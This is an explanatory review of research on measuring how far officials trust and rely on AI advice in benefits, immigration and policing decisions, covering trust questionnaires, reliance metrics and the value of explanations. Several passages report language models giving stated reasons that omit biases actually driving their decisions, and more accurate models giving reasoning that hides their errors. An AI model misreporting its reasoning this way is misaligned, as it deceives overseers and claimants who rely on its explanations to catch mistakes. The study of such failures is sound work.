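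A single scale didn't fit the answers well, scoring 0.89 on a common index of fit where 0.95 or more counts as good. The researchers then separated trust from distrust and dropped two weak statements, about being wary of the AI and being familiar with it, which raised the score to 0.96. However, another index still missed its target, and the fit was poor in three of the four scenarios.

The ratings also suggest that distrust is more than low trust. After watching the failing chatbot, people gave it an average trust rating of 1.8, close to the minimum. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, it would have averaged about 6.2, but it averaged 4.6. One likely reason is that several of the distrust statements are about bad intentions, and a chatbot that gets basic facts wrong is incompetent rather than deceitful. Similarly, a caseworker might think a benefits system that misreads irregular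 earnings is useless on the plasterer's claim without thinking it deceitful.

Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining the statements into one score. Suppose a new recruit who has never used the system marks 4 for everything. Her average is 4.0. An experienced colleague marks 6 on every trust statement, because the system handles salaried workers' claims well, and 6 on every distrust statement, because it has misled her about self-employed people. Her average is 4.3 once the distrust statements are reverse-scored. The two scores are nearly the same, although the recruit has no opinion and her colleague strongly trusts the system in some cases and distrusts it in others. Researchers could not use the combined score to test Visser and colleagues' suggestion that distrust can exist alongside high trust.

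McGrath and colleagues (2025) judged the questionnaire more favourably in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In two studies, each with 270 people, participants read a description of an AI application, such as a medical app or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Some read that it performed well or acted fairly, and others read that it did not. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions, a very large difference. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations.

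McGrath and colleagues then produced a short form with three statements: that the person is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form worked about as well as the full one. It also showed lower trust in an unfair system, although none of the three statements mentions fairness.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. McGrath and colleagues also found that the answers fell into a trust group and a distrust group, but they think the split could be an artefact, because people may answer negative statements differently from positive ones whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt with evidence that distrust is more closely linked to negative feelings than trust is to their absence. However, they also measured feelings with positive and negative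 words, so the same tendency could explain part of that pattern, and they accept that their design can't settle the question. An agency loses nothing by reporting the two scores separately, because it can still combine them later if the split turns out to be an artefact.

Both teams compared obviously good systems with obviously bad ones. An agency would more often want to know whether its staff had noticed accuracy fall from 90% to 80%, and neither study shows that the questionnaire could detect that.

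### What a trust score leaves out

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by pointing to its consistency, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements with similar spreads of answers and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Alpha was excellent for both the full questionnaire (about 0.94) and the short form (0.97). With three statements, an alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92, which means people were giving almost the same answer three times. The short form is therefore precise, but consistent answers don't show that it measures trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), an earlier version of Scharowski and colleagues' paper, raises the possibility that the questionnaire measures how trustworthy a system seems. A caseworker may well believe a system is reliable and still be unwilling to depend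 on it when a family's rent is at stake.

Stated intentions also do not tell an agency how people will behave. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, a model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions. The figure is high partly because participants rated their trust and their intentions within minutes of each other, after reading about a system they never used. Behaviour is harder to predict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reports therefore accounted for 18% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 6% in the student-support experiment.

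Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. A trust score of 6 may suit a system that is right on 95% of claims but be much too high for one that is right on 60%, and nobody has worked out which score should go with which accuracy. Jacovi and Miller's test, which measures trust before and after a change in the system, is more informative than a single score. An agency can also ask staff to estimate the system's accuracy as a percentage and compare their estimates with the real figure, as researchers did with the Los Angeles caseworkers.

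A caseworker's trust may also vary from claim to claim. A caseworker who would rate the system 6 for salaried workers and 2 for self-employed people may give it 4 overall, and so may a colleague who trusts it moderately on every claim. Researchers usually ask for ratings only at the end of a task, because 12 questions would interrupt the work. A set of three questions is short enough to ask more often, or separately for each kind of claim.

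### Counting what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is how often people's final decisions match the advice:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the advice / all decisions

To exclude cases where the person would have made the same decision alone, researchers ask for a first answer, show the advice, and let the person answer again. They can then estimate the reliance level that Guo and colleagues define, which other researchers call the switch fraction:

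switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

When the decision is an amount, such as a household's weekly income, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice. If a caseworker first estimates £200, the system suggests £300 and she settles on £250, she has moved half the distance, so the "weight of advice" is 0.5.

None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. For that, researchers calculate two error rates:

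over-reliance rate = incorrect advice followed / all incorrect advice

under-reliance rate = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

These rates still don't separate people whom the advice misled from people who were wrong to begin with. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of measures that use the first answer as well. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that they keep after incorrect advice:

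RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

RSR = right first answers kept after incorrect advice / all right first answers followed by incorrect advice

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A person who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always keeps her initial answer scores the reverse.

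A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis list the names that three groups of researchers give these cases. The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer. The "appropriateness" view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, and the "dominance" view is based on whether the AI's influence improves or worsens decisions.

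| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
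| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The names can be confusing. A caseworker who starts with the wrong answer and then follows correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, although most people would say she used the advice as intended. Ten of the 22 studies in the review take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

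### One caseworker, six measures

Suppose a caseworker decides 100 claims and records a first answer, to pay or refuse, before she sees the system's advice. Her first answer matches the advice on 50 claims, and both are right on 45 of these. She keeps all 50 answers. She and the system disagree on the other 50 claims, and since there are only two options, one of them is right each time. The system is right on 40 and she is right on 10. After seeing the advice, she corrects 30 of those 40 wrong answers but keeps only 2 of her 10 right ones.

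| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | (50 + 30 + 8) / 100 | 88% |
| Switch fraction | (30 + 8) / 50 | 76% |
| Over-reliance rate | (5 + 8) / 15 | 87% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10 / 85 | 12% |
| RAIR | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |
| RSR | 2 / 10 | 0.20 |

The system is right on 85 claims, and she agrees with it on 88, so her agreement fraction makes her look well calibrated. But on eight of the ten claims where she was initially right and the system was wrong, she switched to the system's answer. She overruled it on 12 claims and was right on only two of them. She ends with 77 correct decisions, far more than the 55 she would have made alone but eight fewer than if she had always followed the system.

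The result also depends on the formula used. Raees and Papangelis define the over-reliance rate in their appendix as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all first answers that differed from the advice. By that formula, the caseworker's rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%, instead of 87%. Comparing over-reliance rates from two studies therefore requires checking the denominator each used.

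Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two measures into one number by dividing the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow harmful advice. For the caseworker this is 0.75 divided by 0.80, or 0.94, so she followed the system slightly more often when it was wrong. The ratio is convenient for ranking, but it doesn't show how high either rate is. Someone who follows 2% of helpful advice and 1% of harmful advice scores 2.0, and would rank above someone who follows all the helpful advice and 60% of the harmful advice, who scores 1.67.

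Bo and colleagues also had to adapt the definitions for questions with more than two options, where a person can switch from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer that the model suggested. RAIR and RSR exclude these switches because the person's first answer and the advice were both wrong, but Bo and colleagues count them as over-reliance. A caseworker choosing between several reasons for refusing a claim could make the same kind of switch.

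### Why researchers report both RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's prediction, while the rest also saw which words had influenced it. RAIR was 30% without the highlighted words and 39% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR hardly differed, at 72% and 69%. Average trust was also almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in RAIR.

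People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice (a higher RAIR) and more of its incorrect advice (a lower RSR). Both links were statistically clear but weak. Increasing such people's trust would probably prevent some errors and cause others. An agency would need to know how often the system was wrong to say which effect was larger.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows more clearly why one measure is not enough. People who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the example-based explanations look like a clear success.

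An overall score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected incorrect advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the overall gain as a sign that people had become better at telling correct from incorrect advice.

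### Where the behavioural measures fall short

All the measures that score reliance as right or wrong need a ground truth, so they are hard to apply to many bail and child-protection decisions. RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction also need a first answer, given before the person sees the advice. Officials seldom record one at work, and in most offices the recommendation is already on the screen when the caseworker opens the file. All but two of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer, but doing so changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case may react differently to advice and may stick to their first answer. They think this could help explain why RAIR was so low in their experiment. Caseworkers who see the advice first, as they normally would, might be more easily misled, so their RSR could be higher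 in a test than at work.

Researchers can give advice to some people and not others, as Gosciak and colleagues did with the Los Angeles caseworkers, instead of asking everyone for an answer before showing them the advice. This shows the average effect of the advice but not whose mind it changed. Schemmer and colleagues suggest building a model of how people decide without advice and using its predictions in place of those first answers. A benefits office could train such a model on old files, but its measure of reliance would then depend on another imperfect prediction.

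RSR is often based on very few cases, because it counts only those where the system was wrong and the person was right. The caseworker in the example had ten such claims out of 100 and stuck to her own answer in two. The 95% confidence interval for her RSR runs from about 3% to 56%, so she might be very poor at resisting bad advice or about average. To get more of these cases, researchers include extra errors. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. If people sensed that it was right only half the time, following it less than a third of the time is hard to call under-reliance. Officials who see an error once in ten files may be much less watchful than the people in such studies.

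A low RSR may not be the official's fault. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person could learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all of a system's errors are random and it is more accurate than the official, she makes the fewest mistakes by always following it. Her RSR would then be zero, and training her to resist the system would make her decisions worse.

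Guo and colleagues object more generally to judging reliance by the outcome of each case. Suppose a system is right on 95% of claims like the one a caseworker is reviewing, and nothing in the file suggests a mistake. She is sensible to follow its advice, but if the advice is wrong, the usual measures count her decision as over-reliance. These measures also give a close call the same weight as a case where she had strong reasons for doubt.

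Guo and colleagues' own standard is the ideal decision-maker described earlier. In the example of 100 claims, the baseline is 85 correct decisions, which anyone could reach by always following the system. Picking the right side in every disagreement would produce 95. The best achievable score is between the two, depending on how well one can tell from the files who is right. This standard is fairer, but estimating it requires data on many similar cases, which an agency with a new system won't have.

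RAIR and RSR also leave out every case where the first answer matched the advice. In the example, five claimants got the wrong decision because the caseworker and the system made the same mistake. If both are biased against self-employed people, she could have excellent scores and still refuse the plasterer and others like him. An agency that uses these measures should therefore also report the accuracy of final decisions, both overall and separately for the groups most likely to be harmed by a shared bias.

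The participants in most experiments are very different from officials. Lay people, mostly recruited online, took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying birds and solving mazes, and seven of the studies used simulated advice instead of a working AI. Most of the studies measured reliance over a single short session. Thirteen studies calculated an over-reliance rate, but only eight calculated an under-reliance rate. The formulas apply equally well to caseworkers, but a typical RAIR from these studies is a poor guide to what an agency would find among its own staff.

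Chatbots are even harder to fit into these formulas. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that measures of agreement and switching assume one piece of advice, one decision and one right answer. A caseworker might ask a chatbot several questions about the plasterer's earnings, accept its account of one rule, ignore its conclusion and copy a sentence into her letter to him. Her reliance can't be tied to a single answer, and some of what she used may be right and some wrong.

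Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a chatbot's text remains in the final document, how its influence changes over a conversation, and how often people open the sources it cites. These measures provide useful evidence, but someone who has checked a correct letter and someone who has not read it will both send it unchanged. They also suggest planting known errors in test conversations, which would distinguish between these two people. Another measure they propose is whether people achieved what they wanted. For a benefits office the goal is a correct decision, so this measure still requires knowing what the correct decision was.

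### What questionnaires are still good for

Behavioural measures can show that a caseworker rejects a quarter of the advice that would have corrected her, but not why. She may distrust the system, misunderstand its output or be under pressure to refuse fewer claims. Each cause calls for a different response, and asking her is the easiest way to find out which applies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that reported reliance on the AI was lower among people who checked the underlying evidence more often and higher among those who used its explanations more often. Asking staff what they look at could help an agency interpret their decisions.

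Questionnaires can also detect changes months before they show up in a record of decisions. If the law changes and the software still applies the old rules, tribunals may take a long time to establish which refusals were wrong. An agency could ask its caseworkers the three short questions every week, separately for each kind of claim. If ratings suddenly dropped for claims from self-employed people, the agency would have good reason to check some of those files. Steady ratings would be weak reassurance, since the staff might not have noticed the errors. Staff may also give the answers they think their managers want, so an agency should collect the ratings anonymously and never use them to assess individuals.

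In child protection and other work where the right answer may never be known, staff opinions are among the few kinds of evidence available. Workers can describe cases where a score seems to ignore something important, and an agency can investigate them. Workers' average trust in the score would be much less useful, because nobody could say how high that trust should be.

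## How are explanations supposed to help officials rely on AI correctly?

A caseworker who knows that a system is right on 85% of claims still has to find the other 15%. The usual argument for explanations is that they help her do this. It has four steps:

1. The system is more accurate on some claims than on others, so no single level of reliance suits them all.
2. The explanation shows what the output for this claim rests on, such as an income figure or a rule.
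3. The official compares this with the file and the law.
4. If they conflict, she overrides the system. If they agree, she has a reason to follow it.

An explanation that works this way helps officials tell correct advice from incorrect advice, so they make more correct decisions after both. An explanation that only makes the system more persuasive leads them to accept more of its incorrect advice as well as more of its correct advice.

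### One claim, checked twice

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces a 2020 California appeal decision about a man who lived alone and received CalFresh, the state's version of SNAP. He earned $336 every two weeks from a part-time job, and a payment report showed another $900 every two weeks in unemployment benefit. The county converted these to monthly amounts of $728.11 and $1,950.30, a total of $2,678.41. The ordinary income limit for one person was $1,354, and some households had a higher limit of $2,082. His income was over both limits, so the county was right to stop his food assistance.

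Suppose that an AI system recommends stopping it and gives this explanation: "Monthly income is $2,678.41, including $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. This is above the limit." But the unemployment benefit has ended, and a letter in the file confirms this. The caseworker sees the $1,950.30, remembers the letter and checks the rules, which count only income that a household can reasonably expect to receive. The man's income is actually $728.11, so she overrides the system. If she had seen only the recommendation, she would not have known which fact to check.

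In another version of the claim, the man never received unemployment benefit, and the payment report attached somebody else's payments to his record. The system gives the same explanation, and the caseworker checks it just as carefully. The report shows $900 every two weeks, the arithmetic is right and the total is above the limit. California treats these reports as verified when they arrive, so she has no duty to confirm the payments with him. She stops his food assistance, although he lives on $728.11 a month, and is probably more confident in doing so than if she had seen no explanation. Only the man or a second source, such as his bank statements, could have revealed the error. HMRC's staff had the same problem with the missing return flights.

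Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general version of this point. Let X be the information in the file, including everything the system used, Ŷ the system's output and Z an explanation computed from the two. If R is the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets, then:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An explanation adds nothing for an official who already makes perfect use of the file. Real caseworkers overlook letters in the file, so an explanation can help them use what it contains, but can't reveal its errors. The proof assumes that the official can see all the system's inputs. If she sees only a risk score, an explanation may well give her new information.

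### What has to go right

An explanation can protect a claimant from wrong advice only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, and the error is visible in it. The official also needs some independent knowledge of the facts or the law to recognise the error. Checking must take less effort than deciding the claim from scratch, or she gains nothing from the explanation. She must also be free to override the system.

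Officials can fail to correct most errors even when each of these requirements is usually met, because a correction depends on all of them. Suppose a system is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 claims and the error shows in the explanation 60% of the time. Officials read 70% of those explanations closely, recognise 80% of the errors in the ones they read, and can act on 90% of the errors they recognise. They correct about 30% of the system's mistakes (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), which leaves about 700 people with a wrong decision.

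Explanations can also cause errors. If officials reject 4% of the 9,000 correct recommendations because the reasons given look wrong, they make 360 new mistakes, more than the 300 or so they prevent.

### What an official can check

The type of explanation determines what she can compare with the file and the law.

| Explanation | Example from the CalFresh claim | What she can check | What may stay hidden |
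|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weighting | Unemployment benefit counted heavily towards refusal, household size slightly | Whether the inputs are true, and whether any should not count | Whether the weights are right |
| Rule trace | Wages plus benefit give the total; the total is over the limit; so he is ineligible | Each step against the regulations | False inputs, and exceptions that nobody programmed |
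| Counterfactual | The system would have recommended payment if his income had been below the limit | Whether his true income is below it | Other factors that affected the output |
| Similar past case | The county refused a single person with the same income in May | Whether the two cases differ in a way that matters | Whether the earlier decision was right |
| Quoted policy source | The paragraph of the regulations that sets the limit | Whether it is genuine, current and relevant | Facts missing from the file |
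| Language model's written reasons | A paragraph that may combine any of these | Each statement about the facts or the law | Whether these reasons produced the output |

Feature weightings are common in research but hard to use when assessing a benefit claim. A caseworker can compare an income figure with a payslip, and she may notice a factor that should not be there, such as nationality. But no regulation sets how heavily household size should count, so she has nothing to compare the weightings with.

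A rule trace suits benefits law much better, because the law consists largely of rules. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) describes how early expert systems, which applied rules written by people, explained their advice by listing the rules they had used. A model that has learned statistical patterns from past cases has no such list. Software can build a readable approximation of the model, but then the official has to trust the approximation as well.

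When Guo and colleagues analysed medical records and chest X-rays, similar past cases carried more information about the right decision than feature weightings did. Neither carried nearly as much as the patient's full record, so a doctor would still have to read it. A caseworker shown an earlier refusal would also have to ask whether that refusal was correct.

A quoted policy can settle a question about the law, but it doesn't show whether the official has enough facts to apply it. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on 250 questions about unemployment benefit in Colorado. They gave the systems the relevant law and the state's guidance, but withheld facts needed for the decision in 56% of the questions. The systems answered 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly. In the incomplete cases, they correctly said that more information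 was needed only 15% of the time on average. When they failed to say so, a caseworker checking the quoted law could easily find it genuine and relevant, even though facts were missing.

Telling the models not to guess helped, but made some of them too cautious. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. Afane and colleagues did better with a method that listed the facts required by law, marked each one as present or missing, and reviewed the list before deciding. It was 89% accurate on both kinds of case. However, Afane and colleagues did not test the method with adjudicators, and the models they used are now well behind the best. Still, a list of missing facts would have an advantage over the other explanations, because a caseworker could see from it what to ask the claimant.

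### Are a language model's reasons the real ones?

An official can't tell whether a model's written reasons are faithful just by reading them. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the stated reason implies. If the stated reason for rejecting an application is missing proof of rent, adding the proof should affect the decision.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran a test of this kind on small open models answering trivia questions. Each model chose between several candidates and named a fact as missing from the profile of one it had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. About 32% of the specific complaints were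 false because the profile already contained the fact. A caseworker could catch that kind of error by checking the file.

An official could not catch a reason that was missing from the model's explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that gender, race, English proficiency and formality of writing affected language models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasoning. The study covered seven models and three decision tasks.

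Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict what it would do on related inputs. It did for every model tested, and explanations from the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to the input would reverse their answer, then made the change. The answer reversed 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Written explanations therefore contain information about how a model behaves, but they are incomplete. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a model may give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice.

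For a single decision, the faithfulness of an explanation may matter less than it seems. If a model's explanation for refusing a claim is that the claimant's income is over the limit, and the caseworker confirms both the income and the limit, the refusal is correct even if the model reached it some other way. Faithfulness matters a great deal over many claims, because unfaithful explanations can hide bias. Suppose a model is more likely to refuse people who write poor English, but its explanation for each refusal cites a real gap in the paperwork. Caseworkers can confirm every gap without seeing that fluent applicants with the same gaps are getting paid. Finding this bias requires comparing decisions across applicants.

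### Explanations as a way to verify answers

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with a decision only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. It compares a good explanation to a path drawn through a maze. Finding the way out may take a long time, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is quick. A passage from a trusted source that directly answers a factual question works the same way.

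Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which often doesn't help much in judging whether the answer is right. An explanation can be believable even when the answer is wrong, as in the version of the CalFresh claim with the false payment report. If the answer is right but the explanation is flawed, an official who notices the flaw may reject correct advice. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the claim herself and saves no time.

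Fok and Weld tabulated results from 29 decision tasks in earlier studies. In five, people given explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanations in all five let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that the explanations in the other 24 did not. In 21 of those, there was no such gain, and in the other three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. All 29 results fit their theory, but they classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, so this is weaker evidence than a new experiment.

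Checking an explanation can also show that the AI's reasoning is wrong without showing what the right answer is. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, a caseworker who finds that a stated reason for refusal is false still has to check the remaining conditions, because another rule may exclude the claimant. For predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss court, no explanation can let a judge verify the answer when she decides. An explanation can only help her check the information behind the prediction.

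Better models don't necessarily give reasons that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning, though both the difference and the study were small. The researchers then used language models in place of human judges to compare seven models, and found that the more accurate models tended to give reasons that made their errors harder to detect. Rewording the reasons or adding statements of confidence didn't solve the problem, but adding information from outside the original answer did, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. For a benefits office, the equivalent would be a second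 record of the claimant's income.

### When checking is worth the effort

An official may have a checkable explanation and still not check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. One way to write this down is that an official checks when

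q · d · B > k

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that checking reveals the error, B the value to her of avoiding it, and k the effort of checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

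In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Such a maze takes a lot of work to solve alone, so the path saved people much more effort. When the AI gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

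These experiments are good evidence that an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes errors easy to spot. They are weaker evidence about benefits offices, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that visibly broke the rules of the maze, whereas a false payment report contains no such visible error. The participants also had little at stake, and solving a maze takes no professional knowledge.

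The account still suggests where an office might go wrong. The value in the formula is the value to the official, and a wrongful refusal may hardly affect her, even if it leaves the claimant unable to pay his rent. Officials may also check less as a system improves, because q falls. A paragraph of written reasons beside a thick file is more like the written directions than the highlighted path. An explanation that linked each figure to the payslip or letter it came from would be quicker to check.

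### Objections from government

De Bruijn and colleagues doubt that explanations can do as much in government as their supporters hope. They raise seven objections, mainly about explanations for the public:

- Most people lack the expertise to assess an explanation.
- The experts who write explanations make disputable choices about what to include.
- Data and models change, so explanations go out of date.
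- Several algorithms and data sources may contribute to one result.
- Outcomes depend on individual circumstances, so a general explanation may not fit a particular person.
- Many public problems have no agreed definition or solution.
- The cause given in an explanation may not be the one the system used.

A trained caseworker knows the rules and has the file, so lack of expertise is less of a problem for her. The objection about several data sources is more serious for her, as it was for the HMRC staff who worked from the Home Office's travel data. In child protection, an explanation can show why a score is high, but it can't determine how much risk justifies removing a child.

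Officials may also lack the power to act on what they learn from an explanation. De Bruijn and colleagues describe a British immigration system that sorted applications by how much scrutiny they needed. Caseworkers made the final decision, but they may not have had the skill or freedom to contest the algorithm. The paper also discusses American courts where judges could ignore a risk score but had to justify doing so. If officials have to write down their reasons only when they disagree, following wrong advice is less work than correcting it.

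De Bruijn and colleagues base these objections on three cases and a review of earlier research, and did not test how explanations affect officials. They propose, among other changes, that officials explain the decision instead of the AI. A judge, for example, already has to give reasons for a verdict, and "the algorithm recommended it" is not a sufficient reason. Explaining the decision could make officials think harder about the AI's advice, though a busy caseworker might copy the system's reasons into her letter.

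### Checking the reasons against the law

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla propose using software to check whether the reasons for a decision are legally valid. They used a language model to translate California's CalFresh regulations into logical rules. For example, one rule says that a household is not eligible if its gross income is above the limit for its size. The model also translated the reasons the agency had given in each case. A program called a solver then tested whether the rules, the facts, the reasons and the decision could all be true together. If they couldn't, it identified the rules involved in the conflict.

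They tested the system on 50 appeal cases about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. To create invalid explanations, they kept the agency's reasons and reversed the decision, so that a letter might approve a claim because the income was too high. The system distinguished valid from invalid explanations with about 98% accuracy, but was less reliable at identifying the relevant rule, especially in income cases. Few real letters contradict themselves so plainly, and each test case depended on a single rule, so the result is little evidence that the system would catch subtler mistakes, such as a missed exception.

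The check could still do some of the legal work for a caseworker, who would otherwise have to look up each rule, but its value depends on encoding the right rules. A person with a monthly income of $1,700 would be over the ordinary CalFresh limit but under the higher one, so using the wrong limit could make an incorrect refusal look valid. A failed check also doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because the agency may have reached the right result and explained it badly.

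A decision can pass the check and still be wrong. The man with somebody else's payments on his record would not qualify for food assistance if his income really were $2,678.41, so the reasons for stopping his assistance are legally valid. They would pass the software's check, but someone would still have to ask him whether he had received the money.

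## Do explanations improve officials' reliance in practice?

Few experiments have tested whether explanations help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice in government decisions. Three of the experiments that come closest are from the Netherlands and concern immigration and policing.

### Immigration decisions with visible rules

In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) asked people to grant or refuse 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit. They based the cases on the Dutch immigration service's rules and gave participants the relevant law.

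In one of the experiment's three conditions, people decided without advice. In another, they saw a machine-learning model's suggested decision and its level of certainty, but no reasons. In the third, the suggestion came from business rules, which are instructions that people write to put the law into software, and participants could see the rules and data behind each suggestion. Both tools were wrong half the time, and participants didn't find out during the test which of their decisions were right.

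| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No advice | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never applied for a Dutch visa or permit | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Had applied for one | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Everyone | 23.2 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

Someone who followed every suggestion would have got only 15 decisions right, so people can't have improved just by agreeing more. When there are two options and half of the advice is wrong, the average score also reveals how well people told good advice from bad:

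share of correct advice followed − share of incorrect advice followed = 2 × (share of decisions that are right) − 1

By this formula, which Janssen and colleagues do not use, people followed correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones by 64 percentage points with machine learning and 72 points with visible rules. Of the three government experiments, this one gives the most support for explanations.

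It is still unclear how much of the difference the explanations caused. The gap between the two tools was little more than one decision in 30. The published significance test covers all three conditions together, but a rough calculation from the reported variances gives p = 0.03 for this gap, if every score came from a different person. (The paper is unclear about whether they did.)

The two tools also made different kinds of mistake. The rules failed on ambiguous wording and exceptions that nobody had coded, while the model failed because of errors in its training data and subtle differences between cases. The rules' mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. Seeing the rules could also have reminded people of the law, which would have helped them even without a suggestion. A cleaner test would have given everyone the same rule-based suggestions and hidden the rules from half of them.

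The participants were mainly master's students whose courses prepared them for government work, along with a few civil servants, because Janssen and colleagues couldn't recruit enough staff from the immigration service. The test took between 20 and 75 minutes, and some people gave up, so those who finished may have been more patient than an official with a full caseload.

The paper concludes that explainable AI combined with experience helps people detect wrong suggestions. But "experienced" means having applied for a Dutch visa or permit, as the international students had. Without any advice, these participants already got four more decisions right than the others. Visible rules then raised their average by 2.1 decisions, compared with 3.1 for the others, so there is no sign that experience helped them use the rules better. Experienced participants who saw the rules still got almost three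 decisions in 30 wrong.

### Advice that officers already agreed with

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen surveyed 124 Dutch police officers online. The survey described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and asked officers to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI, modelled on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

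The researchers first interviewed officers to find out which place most would choose from experience. They then decided at random whether the AI recommended that place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason. Officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fitted professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
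| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

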